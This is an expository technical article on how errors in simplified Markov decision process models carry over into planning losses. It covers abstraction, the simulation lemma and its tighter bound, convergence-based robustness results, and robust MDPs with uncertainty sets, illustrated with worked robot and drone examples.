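# Trusting a simplified model of the environment: abstraction error, uncertainty sets, and what holds when the truth lies outside them

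## Simplified models used for planning and how they differ from the world

Planning under uncertainty, a subject in artificial intelligence, control engineering and operations research, is the study of how to choose actions whose results are partly a matter of chance. A planner uses a model of its environment that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. It searches the model for the best course of action, which a robot, a controller or a person then carries out in the real environment. The model is always simpler than that environment. It treats different situations as one, takes its probabilities from a limited number of observations and leaves things out, so a plan that is best in the model may work poorly in the real environment. Since the mid-2000s, a growing literature has addressed this problem by replacing the single model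 with a set of models, called the uncertainty set, and choosing the plan that does best under the worst model in the set.

### The parts of a planning model

Most of this literature uses the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its parts, and the quantities that planners compute from them, are these, with a delivery robot as the illustration:

- A state $s$ is one of the situations that the model tells apart, such as "at the loading dock" or "parcel delivered".
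- An action $a$ is something the planner can choose in a state, such as taking a particular corridor.
- The transition kernel $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.
- A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$; many policies simply fix one action per state.
- The discounted return $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ adds up the rewards $r_t$ from each step, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
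- The value $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[G \mid s_0 = s]$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ from starting state $s$.
- The reachability probability $\Pr^{\pi}(s \to T)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$, starting in $s$, ever arrives in a set $T$ of target states.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action fully determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of what happened earlier (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

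*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes a procedure for computing the highest achievable probability of reaching a target state. The planner assigns 1 to the target states and 0 to all others. It then updates each non-target state to the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities, under the action that makes this average largest. It repeats the update until the values settle. The procedure never checks the model's transition probabilities against the real environment, so it produces an equally precise-looking answer when they are wrong.

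### Why planners simplify

The plainest reason to simplify a model is size. Every yes-or-no fact added to a model doubles the number of states, so thirty such facts give more than a billion. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses a toy world of eight by eight cells with one key and one door, and the part relevant to the task already has 16,384 states. In software and hardware verification, this growth is called the state-explosion problem, and Suilen and colleagues note that it often prevents anyone from building the full model.

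Limited computing power is another reason to simplify. A physics simulator that modeled every bend in a robot's arm and every dent in the object it grips would run far too slowly to be useful. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists the simplifications that simulators use instead, including perfectly rigid bodies and contact at single points.

Adding detail to a model leaves less data for each estimate. Six hundred logged trips give a decent estimate of a robot's overall success rate, but splitting the log by wet or dry floor, hour of the day and three levels of crowding leaves an average of about four trips per group, too few to estimate each group's success rate well.

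The usual remedy is abstraction, a smaller model in which one state stands for many real situations. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function $\phi$ that maps each detailed state $s$ to an abstract state $z = \phi(s)$ and may map several detailed states to the same one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the aim as grouping similar states "in a way that doesn't change anything important" about the problem, and preserving what is important is the hard part.

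The abstract state needs transition probabilities of its own, and both works get them by averaging:

$$P_{\phi}(z' \mid z, a) = \sum_{s \in z} w(s) \sum_{s' \in z'} P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here the weights $w(s)$ of the detailed states inside $z$ add up to one, but the definition doesn't otherwise specify their values. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes, as a natural choice, weighting each detailed state by how often the agent visits it. Anyone who computes a success rate from a log uses these weights, knowingly or not.

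### Two routes, one hidden floor

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route, which crosses a stretch of floor that is sometimes wet, or a long route that avoids it. The short route succeeds with probability 0.98 when the floor is dry and 0.80 when it is wet. The long route succeeds with probability 0.90 in either case. The model has one state for both floor conditions. Five sixths of past trips were dry, so the averaging formula gives the short route a success probability of $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.98 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.80 = 0.95$.

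| Route | True success, dry floor | True success, wet floor | Success in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Long | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The planner picks the short route because its success rate in the model is 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the other route. If the robot must always take the same route, this is the better choice for the past mix of weather, and for any mix in which more than five ninths of trips are dry. In a wet season, the model's estimate for the short route is still 0.95, but the robot succeeds on only 80 percent of its trips, when the other route would have given 90 percent.

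Merging the two floors also violates the Markov assumption. If the robot slipped ten minutes ago, the floor is probably wet now, so the past carries information that the model ignores. Vereecken and colleagues give an extreme example in a five-state MDP. They merge two states that look alike but lead to different places, and the agent's previous action determines which of the two it is in. From the merged state, the same action leads to a given successor with probability 1 after one history and probability 0 after the other, so no single transition probability in the abstract model can be right for both.

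The robots in *The STRANDS Project* (2016) planned with an MDP built on a map of places and the connections between them. They ran autonomously for a total of 2,545 hours over four deployments in security and care settings. Each time a robot travelled along a connection, it logged how long the trip took and whether it got through, and the planner preferred connections with short times and high success probabilities. The designers fitted a model that predicted these probabilities for the time of day at which the robot would travel, rather than using one overall rate per connection.

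### Four sources of the gap

The statistician George Box advised scientists to be alert to "what is importantly wrong" with a model, since all models are wrong. In planning, it helps to sort a model's errors by source, because a method that protects against one kind may do nothing about another.

The error in the two-route model comes from merging states. Someone who knows which cases the merged state combines can still bound the error, because the short route's success probability lies between 0.80 and 0.98 whatever the weather. The alternative is to keep the variable, which requires a larger model and more data. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (2026) keeps crowding as a variable. Its route map has a separate distribution of travel times for each number of people on a connection, where a coarser map would have one distribution for all of them.

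Finite data produce a different kind of error. Suppose the 0.95 came from 57 successes in 60 trips. The standard error is then about 0.028, so a true long-run rate of 0.90 is plausible, and the evidence for preferring the short route is weak. A hundred times as many trips would shrink the standard error to about 0.003, but the error from merging the floors would remain, because the extra trips only make the estimate of the average more precise.

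Omitted variables and outcomes are harder to deal with. Leaving out a variable also merges the situations that differ in it, so what separates this case from merged states is whether anyone can list the cases. The robot's designers know about wet floors, but they may never have thought of a caretaker who locks a fire door on some evenings. If the model has no state for a robot stuck behind a locked door, adjusting the probabilities of its existing states won't create one. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot's battery, which simulators rarely include. Its voltage drops under load and varies with temperature and age, and the motors' torque drops with it. A policy trained without a simulated battery therefore relies on torque that the real robot cannot always deliver.

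Finally, the environment changes. Joints wear and floors get wet, so a kernel that was right in spring may be wrong by autumn even if it was estimated well. Some changes follow a pattern that a model can learn. In *Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments Estimating Patterns in Traversability Changes* (2019), a robot learns from its own trips how the passability of routes varies in repeating cycles, and uses the predictions to meet fewer unexpected obstacles. This works for cycles the robot has already been through but helps little with unprecedented changes. More old data may even make matters worse by adding confidence in an estimate that no longer applies.

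The robot had a bad season only because two of these errors occurred together. If the model had kept dry and wet separate, the change in weather would have altered only how often each state occurred, and every success probability in the kernel would have stayed correct. The merged figure would also have stayed correct on average if the mix of weather had not changed.

### Chance and ignorance

Researchers also sort uncertainty by whether more knowledge could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment itself. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the environment. (In work on MDPs, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out, they also go by the names of internal and parametric uncertainty.)

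*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a drone. Gusts of wind push the drone differently on each flight, and weather data can supply a probability distribution for them. The drone's mass is the same on every flight, but nobody has measured it, and the operator knows only that it lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The mass affects where the drone ends up, because in the paper's equations the same push accelerates the lightest possible drone five thirds as much as the heaviest. Nothing in the data makes 0.8 kg more or less likely than 1.2 kg. Badings and colleagues therefore put no probability distribution on the mass and require a controller that works for every value in the range.

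A planner can assume a distribution over the range of possible values, such as a uniform one, and average over it. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, accept this where the likelihoods are known, as in Bayesian methods. Where they are unknown, the average has no justification beyond convenience, and it can hide a bad case. For example, a controller that does well on average over a drone's possible masses may still crash the actual drone. Guarding against every possible mass makes the controller more cautious, and that caution is wasted if the drone turns out to be light.

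The same problem can involve both kinds of uncertainty. A robot's chance of slipping is aleatoric, while doubt over whether that chance is 5 or 10 percent is epistemic. Most uncertainty sets in planning describe this kind of doubt about a probability. The classification depends on what the planner can observe. A robot with no moisture sensor has to treat the state of the floor as random, whereas a robot with one can check it before setting out.

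Suppose someone bolts a camera to the drone, so that it now weighs 1.4 kg. The controller guards against every mass in its range, but the true mass is outside that range. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) separates three situations. Under risk, the probabilities are known and only the outcome is unknown. Under ambiguity, there are several models and it is unclear which one is right. Under misspecification, every model is a simplification and possibly none is right. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines misspecification as the truth lying outside the whole set of models. The opposite condition, in which the true dynamics lie inside the uncertainty set, is called coverage.

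### What "trusting the model" can mean

Trusting a model can mean believing that its predictions are accurate, that the plan made with it is good, or that a promised lower bound on performance holds. Any of these beliefs can be false while another is true.

A more accurate model does not always produce better plans, even in the two-route example. With a badly wrong model that gave the short route 0.70 and the long route 0.50, the robot would still choose the best route on every dry day. The figure of 0.95 is much closer to the truth on a dry day and exactly right for the past mix of days, but it leads the robot to choose the worse route in a wet season.

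Wang and colleagues found the same effect experimentally. They described the state of a toy world with twelve numbers, six of which mattered for fetching the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. The other six were decoys, such as a colour and the position of a wandering object. The researchers built models by adding noise to the true dynamics, on the relevant numbers in some models and on the decoys in others, and used the same planner with each. Two of the models had total prediction errors within 1 percent of each other. The planner reached the goal in 97 percent of attempts with the model that had noise on the decoys, as often as with a perfect model, but in only 37 percent with the model that had noise mostly on the relevant numbers. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone.

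Part of this result follows from the design, because the planner reads only the six relevant numbers and noise on the decoys could not have hurt it. The more informative findings are that the ordinary accuracy score ranked the models poorly and that the ranking depended on the task. When the colour determined which of two goals was correct, noise on the colour became harmful.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in their survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that in larger learning systems also, a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the return of the policy trained on it. They attribute this to different training objectives, since the model is trained to predict well and the policy to achieve high return. *Mismatched No More* (2021) describes two ways the mismatch can arise. An agent may seek out the few states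 where an accurate model errs, or it may never act in a way that exposes the errors of an inaccurate one. In robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between simulator and world the reality gap, and the difference between a policy's return in the two the performance gap. They hold that a policy can transfer successfully even if the reality gap is not closed.

A lower bound on a plan's probability of success is valid if the true probability is at least that high, so a model can be far too pessimistic and still give a valid bound. For the robot's short route, a bound of 80 percent holds on both floors, even in the wet season, when the prediction of 0.95 is off by 0.15 and the long route would be the better plan. A bound of 99 percent would be false on a dry floor, even though the short route is the best available there and the prediction is off by only 0.01. A bound of zero would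 always hold but would be useless, so the robot's owner will want the highest bound that is still safe to promise. How high that bound can be depends on which kernels the planner allowed for and whether the true dynamics are among them.

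## How an error in the model becomes an error in the plan

A model can be nearly right about every step and still badly wrong about the value of a plan, because a plan has many steps and each can add to the error. The simulation lemma bounds the resulting error in value. It goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 1998), which presents an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it along the way. Kearns and Singh needed to know how often the algorithm must visit a state before its estimates there are good enough to plan with, which depends on how much a small error in the probabilities can change a policy's return.

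### The simulation lemma

Let $P$ be the true kernel and $\hat P$ the model's, and let $V^{\pi}$ and $\hat V^{\pi}$ be the values of a policy $\pi$ under each. The model's rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1, so every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. At every state and action, $\hat P$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

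If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, the value of $s$ is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. This holds in the model and in reality, each with its own kernel. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards, and adding and subtracting the term $\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V^{\pi}(s')$ splits what remains in two:

$$V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[V^{\pi}(s') - \hat V^{\pi}(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, \hat V^{\pi}(s')$$

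The first sum is the value error carried over from the next state. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error at any state, an average of such errors cannot exceed $\Delta$, so the first part is at most $\gamma\Delta$.

The second sum is the new error from one wrong step. Turning one distribution into another at total variation distance $\varepsilon$ means moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from some next states to others. In the worst case it all moves between a state worth nothing and a state worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which changes the average by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Together the two parts give

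$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that count towards the return. It appears twice in the bound, once for how much a single misdirected step can reduce the return and once for the number of steps where this can happen.

In the original lemma, Kearns and Singh measured the error of each transition probability separately and considered returns over a fixed number of steps. They set aside paths that use very unlikely transitions, which contribute little, and showed that the model gives nearly the right probability to each remaining path. Their condition becomes stricter as the number of states grows, because many small errors in single probabilities can add up to a large one. The later version uses total variation distance,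 which already sums these errors, so its condition doesn't depend on the number of states. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the lemma in two parts, one using the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories and the other using the errors at each step.

With an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 3.8 out of a possible 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$, which is still informative. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 99 out of a possible 100, so a policy with a value of 100 in the model might have a value of 1 in the real environment. An error of one percentage point per step would be very small in most applications, but the lemma guarantees almost nothing about its effect over a hundred steps.

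### A leak of one percent

Part of the trouble lies in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion allows the model to misplace a fresh share $\varepsilon$ of the probability at every step. After 100 steps with an error of 0.01, the misplaced shares add up to all of the probability there is, and after 200 steps to twice as much. Lobel and Parr track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the two distributions over states still have in common. Each step preserves at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap, so after 100 steps at least $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, remains. Summing over all steps gives

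$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

No smaller bound can hold for all models with this error, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and in the model it runs forever. In reality, it has a 1 percent chance per step of breaking down permanently and earning nothing more. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the model is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, while the true value is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50.3.

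Lobel and Parr explain this through the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the value as a 1 percent chance at each step that the process ends. The leak adds almost another 1 percent to that chance, so the expected number of rewarded steps falls by almost half.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Lobel and Parr's bound, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
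|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The older bound is about as good for short horizons and small errors, and Lobel and Parr show that it is the best linear approximation to theirs as the error goes to zero. For long horizons, it can be many times the largest possible value. The new bound never exceeds that value, but at $\gamma = 0.999$ it still allows a loss of nine tenths of the value. Such a loss can actually occur, because a leak of 1 percent per step ruins a plan that needs a thousand steps to reach its reward.

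### Why choosing a plan is riskier than evaluating one

The lemma concerns a policy chosen independently of the model. A planner instead searches the model for the policy with the highest value, which favours policies whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose the delivery robot has ten routes, all with a true success rate of 0.90, and the planner estimates each rate from 60 trips. Every single estimate is right on average. The highest of the ten is on average about 0.955, and that is the route the planner chooses and the figure it reports. With a hundred such routes the highest estimate would average about 0.98. Larger planning problems offer far more opportunities for this, since even a model with 20 states and two actions in each has over a million policies that fix one action per state. (Their estimated values are not independent, as many of them share the same transition probabilities,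 so the bias does not grow as fast as the count suggests.)

The effect is not limited to random errors. Write $o(\pi) = \hat V^{\pi} - V^{\pi}$ for the amount by which the model overstates the value of a policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in the model and $\pi^*$ the best in reality. The loss from using the wrong model is then

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \big[\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\big] + o(\hat\pi) - o(\pi^*) \le o(\hat\pi) - o(\pi^*).$$

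The inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest value in the model, so the term in brackets is zero or negative. The loss cannot be negative because $\pi^*$ is the best policy in reality. The model therefore overstates the value of the chosen policy by at least as much as it overstates the value of the truly best one. If the estimate for the best policy is right on average, the predicted value of the chosen policy is either correct or too high on average.

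Neither $o(\hat\pi)$ nor $o(\pi^*)$ can be larger in size than the error bound for a fixed policy, so the loss is at most twice that bound. Lobel and Parr derive the result in the same way. In the older form it reads

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is 7.6 out of 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 198 out of 100 and therefore empty. Doubling the tighter bound gives 99.5.

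The loss can come very close to the doubled bound if the model understates the value of the best policy and overstates that of a bad one, both by nearly the maximum. In a small example, one option earns 1 at every step forever and another always earns nothing. The model wrongly gives the first option a 0.0102 chance per step of falling into a state that earns nothing forever, and the second the same chance of reaching a state that earns 1 forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first option is worth 49.8 in the model and the second 50.2. The planner therefore takes the second and gets nothing instead of 100, although no transition probability in the model was wrong by much more than one percentage point.

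### When a better model brings a better plan

These bounds shrink to zero with the model's error, so in environments with finitely many states and actions, a planner who keeps improving the model will end up with a nearly optimal plan. With continuous states, such as positions and speeds, whether this holds depends on what counts as improving the model.

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, consider a sequence of models that approach the true kernel. They ask whether the predicted optimal cost approaches the true one, which they call continuity. They also ask whether the policy designed for each model, when used in the real system, comes ever closer to the lowest achievable cost. This they call robustness. The answers depend on the kind of convergence:

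| Kind of convergence | What has to agree in the limit | Does the policy become near-optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of every bounded continuous function of the next state | Not in general |
| Setwise | The average of every bounded measurable function of the next state | Not in general |
| Total variation, uniformly over states and actions | The probabilities of all events at once | Yes, if costs are bounded |

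The last row has an explicit bound of the same form as the one above, but with twice the constant. This bound also holds when the agent receives only noisy observations of the state.

In Kara and Yüksel's counterexample for weak convergence, the state is a number between 0 and 2, and in reality every action leads to state 1. In the $n$th model, an agent that starts at 0 can move to $1 - 1/n$ and stay there at no cost. The model's prediction is off by $1/n$, so the error vanishes as $n$ grows. Under this policy, the agent in the model never enters a narrow strip around 1, so the action that the policy prescribes there doesn't affect the predicted cost. In the counterexample, that action has a cost of 3. For every $n$, however accurate the model, the real agent lands on 1 after its first move and incurs a cost of 3 at every step from then on, whereas the best policy incurs no cost.

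The example for setwise convergence divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ever thinner strips, which alternate between two sets. In the model, the agent can always stay within one set, while in reality it lands anywhere in the interval with equal probability. The model's policy prescribes a high-cost action in the other set, which the agent avoids in the model. The policy's average cost per step approaches 1.25, compared with 0.5 for the best policy.

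Both failures occur only if the policy behaves badly in states the model treats as irrelevant. Kara and Yüksel rule this out by requiring the policy to be optimal in the model from every starting state, not just the actual one. Robustness then holds under weak and setwise convergence, provided the action set is compact and the costs and kernels satisfy certain continuity conditions. Value iteration, described in the previous section, meets the requirement because it computes the best action in every state, but a planner that searches only from the current state may not meet it.

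Sensor noise can also remove the problem. If the noise has a probability density, as Gaussian noise does, weak convergence is enough under the same kind of continuity conditions. The agent then cannot tell whether the state lies in a strip of width $2/n$, so its policy cannot depend on that.

The word "uniformly" in the table also matters. In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the agent chooses a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the model draws the next state from the uniform distribution between $u^n$ and $1 + u^n$. For any fixed $u$ below 1, $u^n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, and the model converges to the truth, even in total variation. But the choice that minimizes cost in the model is $u = e^{-1/n}$, for which $u^n$ equals $1/e$ for every $n$. As $n$ grows, the planner's choice moves towards 1, where the model is still wrong. The predicted cost is always 1.1 per step, and the true cost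 is always about 1.42.

Kara and Yüksel cite the example for the failure of both continuity and robustness, but only the prediction fails, because the chosen action is as good as any other in the real system. The plan would fail too if the agent also had an action that reliably cost 1.2 per step. The planner would reject it for the action with a predicted cost of 1.1, whose actual cost is 1.42.

These results are mostly favorable for models learned from data. With finitely many states and actions, weak convergence and convergence in total variation are equivalent. If an agent estimates transition probabilities by counting, and unlimited training would have it try every action in every state infinitely often, the cost of its policies converges to the optimum. With continuous states, the distribution of observed samples generally converges only weakly, because a distribution on finitely many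 points is always at the maximum total variation distance from one with a density. If the random disturbance is known to have a continuous density, a suitable estimator converges in total variation.

These results all assume that the models converge to the truth. The robot's model with the merged floors never does, so the results give no guarantee for that model.

### Measuring the error by distance

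Total variation distance has another drawback for continuous states. If a robot always stops exactly 1 cm from where the model predicts, the true and predicted distributions do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The loss bound at $\gamma = 0.95$ is then 760, even though the return cannot exceed 20.

The Wasserstein distance is better suited to such errors. It is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, which for this robot is 1 cm. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, bound the loss in these terms. If the costs or rewards are right and the kernels differ by at most $W$ in Wasserstein distance at every state and action, then

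$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L\, W,$$

where $L$ is the most by which the model's optimal value changes per unit of distance between states. If moving the robot by 1 cm never changes the value by more than 0.05, the loss at $\gamma = 0.95$ is at most 1.9. Since $L$ refers to the model's own value function, the planner can in principle work it out without knowing the truth, although it still needs $W$.

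The bound gets looser as the problem gets less smooth. Next to a stairwell, a 1 cm change in position can mean falling instead of driving on, so $L$ is very large and the bound is useless. Zhou and colleagues work mainly with problems in which the cost changes gradually with the state and the distance between nearby states grows no faster per step than discounting shrinks its importance.

Zhou and colleagues credit earlier work with much of the result for discounted costs, and describe their own contribution as a common method of proof that also covers the long-run average cost per step. Under suitable conditions, the loss in average cost is at most $2LW$, without any factor that grows with the horizon. The leak example, where a longer horizon made everything worse, does not meet these conditions, because they require one value of $L$ that works for all discount factors close to 1. In the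 model without the leak, the running machine is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ more than the worthless state, and this difference grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The guarantee therefore covers only environments in which a mistake adds a limited amount to the total cost, which excludes those where one wrong step is irrecoverable.

An alternative condition in the same paper requires that the next state be drawn, with some fixed minimum probability, from one distribution shared by all states and actions. In effect, the process restarts every so often, which also keeps the losses from a mistake from building up.

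### Bad predictions and good plans

Behind the Wasserstein bound, Zhou and colleagues have a sharper one, in which the kernel's error counts only through its effect on the average value of the next state:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{s,a}\, \Big|\sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, \hat V^{\hat\pi}(s')\Big|$$

A model that confuses two next states of equal value makes no error by this measure, even if its predictions are poor. That is why noise on irrelevant features did not change the planner's success rate in Wang and colleagues' key-and-door experiment. The same measure also yields the total variation bound. If the values span the whole range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, an error of $\varepsilon$ can shift the average value by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the earlier formula.

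For a fixed policy there is even an exact equation. Applying the first step of the simulation lemma's proof again at each following state gives

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - \hat V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1} e(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, \hat V^{\pi}(s'),$$

where the expectation runs over the states that the policy visits in the real environment. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this identity in matrix form, and Jamieson, in lectures on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, gives its mirror image, with the model's trajectories and the true values. Errors in states that the policy never reaches contribute nothing to the sum, and errors of opposite sign can cancel. The bounds ignore both effects, so the actual error is often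 far below them.

As in the two-route example, even a large error in the predicted values does no harm if it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. The loss is at most $o(\hat\pi) - o(\pi^*)$, so a model that overstates every policy by the same amount causes no loss. Even with unequal errors, the planner chooses the best action in every state if each estimate of an action's long-run value is off by at most $\Delta$ and the best action in every state beats the second best by more than $2\Delta$. The doubled bound on the loss therefore applies only where the actions' values are close enough for the error to change the decision.

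An error that affects every action alike may still change the ranking of plans. A hidden risk of failure that is the same for all plans does the most harm to those whose rewards come late. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and there are two plans. The first earns 0.5 at every step, and the second earns nothing for 60 steps and then 1 at every step. In the model the first is worth 50 and the second 54.7, so the planner chooses the second. If both plans are also subject to the unmodeled leak, a 1 percent chance of failure at each step, their true values are about 25 and 15. The second loses more because it often fails before it earns anything.

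To use any of these bounds, the planner needs some idea of how far the truth may lie from the model. The bounds also extend to a set of models, with the distance measured from the set. The planner can use this distance to choose a plan as well as to compute the possible loss afterward. If it had compared the two plans under the worst kernel within 0.01 of the model, with a worthless state among the possible outcomes, it would have found a value of 25 for the first and 15 for the second, and chosen the first.

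## Uncertainty sets and planning against the worst case

In the last example, the planner compared two plans under the worst kernel near its model, and this changed its choice. Robust planning makes the same comparison for all policies. The planner starts from an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of transition kernels and looks for the policy with the highest value under its own worst kernel:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal P}\ V^{\pi}_P(s_0)$$

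Here $V^{\pi}_P(s_0)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$ if $P$ governs the environment. The inner minimum is the policy's robust value. An MDP with an uncertainty set instead of a single transition kernel is called a robust MDP. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, trace such models to the 1970s and the first efficient solution methods to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

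### A game against nature

The formula describes a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an imaginary opponent, known as nature, then picks the kernel in the set that gives this policy the lowest return. Nature is a device for finding the minimum, so the planner doesn't have to believe that the environment is hostile. The policy's return under the worst kernel is a lower bound on its return under every kernel in the set.

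Trying every policy against every kernel is out of the question, but the game breaks into small pieces if nature can choose separately for each state and action. Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of next-state distributions that nature may use after action $a$ in state $s$. The best robust value then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$\underline V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \underline V(s') \Big]$$

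An ordinary MDP has the same equation without the minimum. Value iteration also solves the robust version. As Grand-Clément shows, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to a single solution. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a hundred rounds leave at most 0.6 percent of the initial error. The policy takes the maximizing action in each state.

### What the robust value guarantees

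The main reason to plan this way is a guarantee, which has the form of an argument with three premises:

1. Coverage holds: the true dynamics lie in the uncertainty set.
2. The model's states and rewards are correct. Its states include every situation that can arise and everything that affects what happens next, and its rewards are the real ones.
3. The planner has computed the policy's robust value exactly, and the agent follows that policy.

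Therefore, the policy's real expected return is at least its robust value.

The robust value is the lowest value the policy has under any kernel in the set. The true kernel is assumed to be in the set, so the policy's value under it is at least the robust value. This guarantee can fail only if a premise is false. The section "What remains of the guarantee when the truth lies outside the set" examines the premise that the true kernel is in the set.

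The third premise is the easiest to relax. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and the last round of value iteration changed no state's value by more than 0.0001, the computed values are within 0.002 of the exact ones. By Grand-Clément's error bound, the resulting policy's robust value is then at most 0.076 below the best possible. A planner can therefore still guarantee the computed value minus 0.078.

A set built from random data contains the true kernel only with some probability. Grand-Clément's guarantee is that the policy achieves at least its worst-case return over the set with at least that probability. The probability can be higher because a true kernel outside the set may still be better for the policy than the worst kernel inside. For example, if the delivery robot's short route succeeds 99 percent of the time and the interval's upper end is 98 percent, the set misses the true kernel, but the policy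 still achieves the guaranteed return.

The conclusion concerns an average over many runs. A route with a guaranteed success rate of 0.88 may still fail on the next trip.

### Finding the worst distribution by hand

The inner minimum is easiest to compute in an interval MDP, where each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. Suppose an action can lead to three states, currently worth 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities in the intervals [0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.6].

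Nature first gives every state its lower bound, which uses 0.6 of the probability. Of the remaining 0.4, it gives 0.3 to the worst state, which brings that state to its upper bound, and 0.1 to the next worst.

| Value of next state | Interval | Lower bound | Added | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

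The worst-case average is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.5$. No other choice gives a lower average, because that would require moving probability from a better state to a worse one, and in every such pair either the worse state is already at its upper bound or the better state is at its lower bound. Suilen and colleagues give this procedure as an algorithm and note that sorting the states in the opposite order yields the best case, which here is 7.5. The planner has to sort the states again in every round of value iteration because their ranking can change as their values do.

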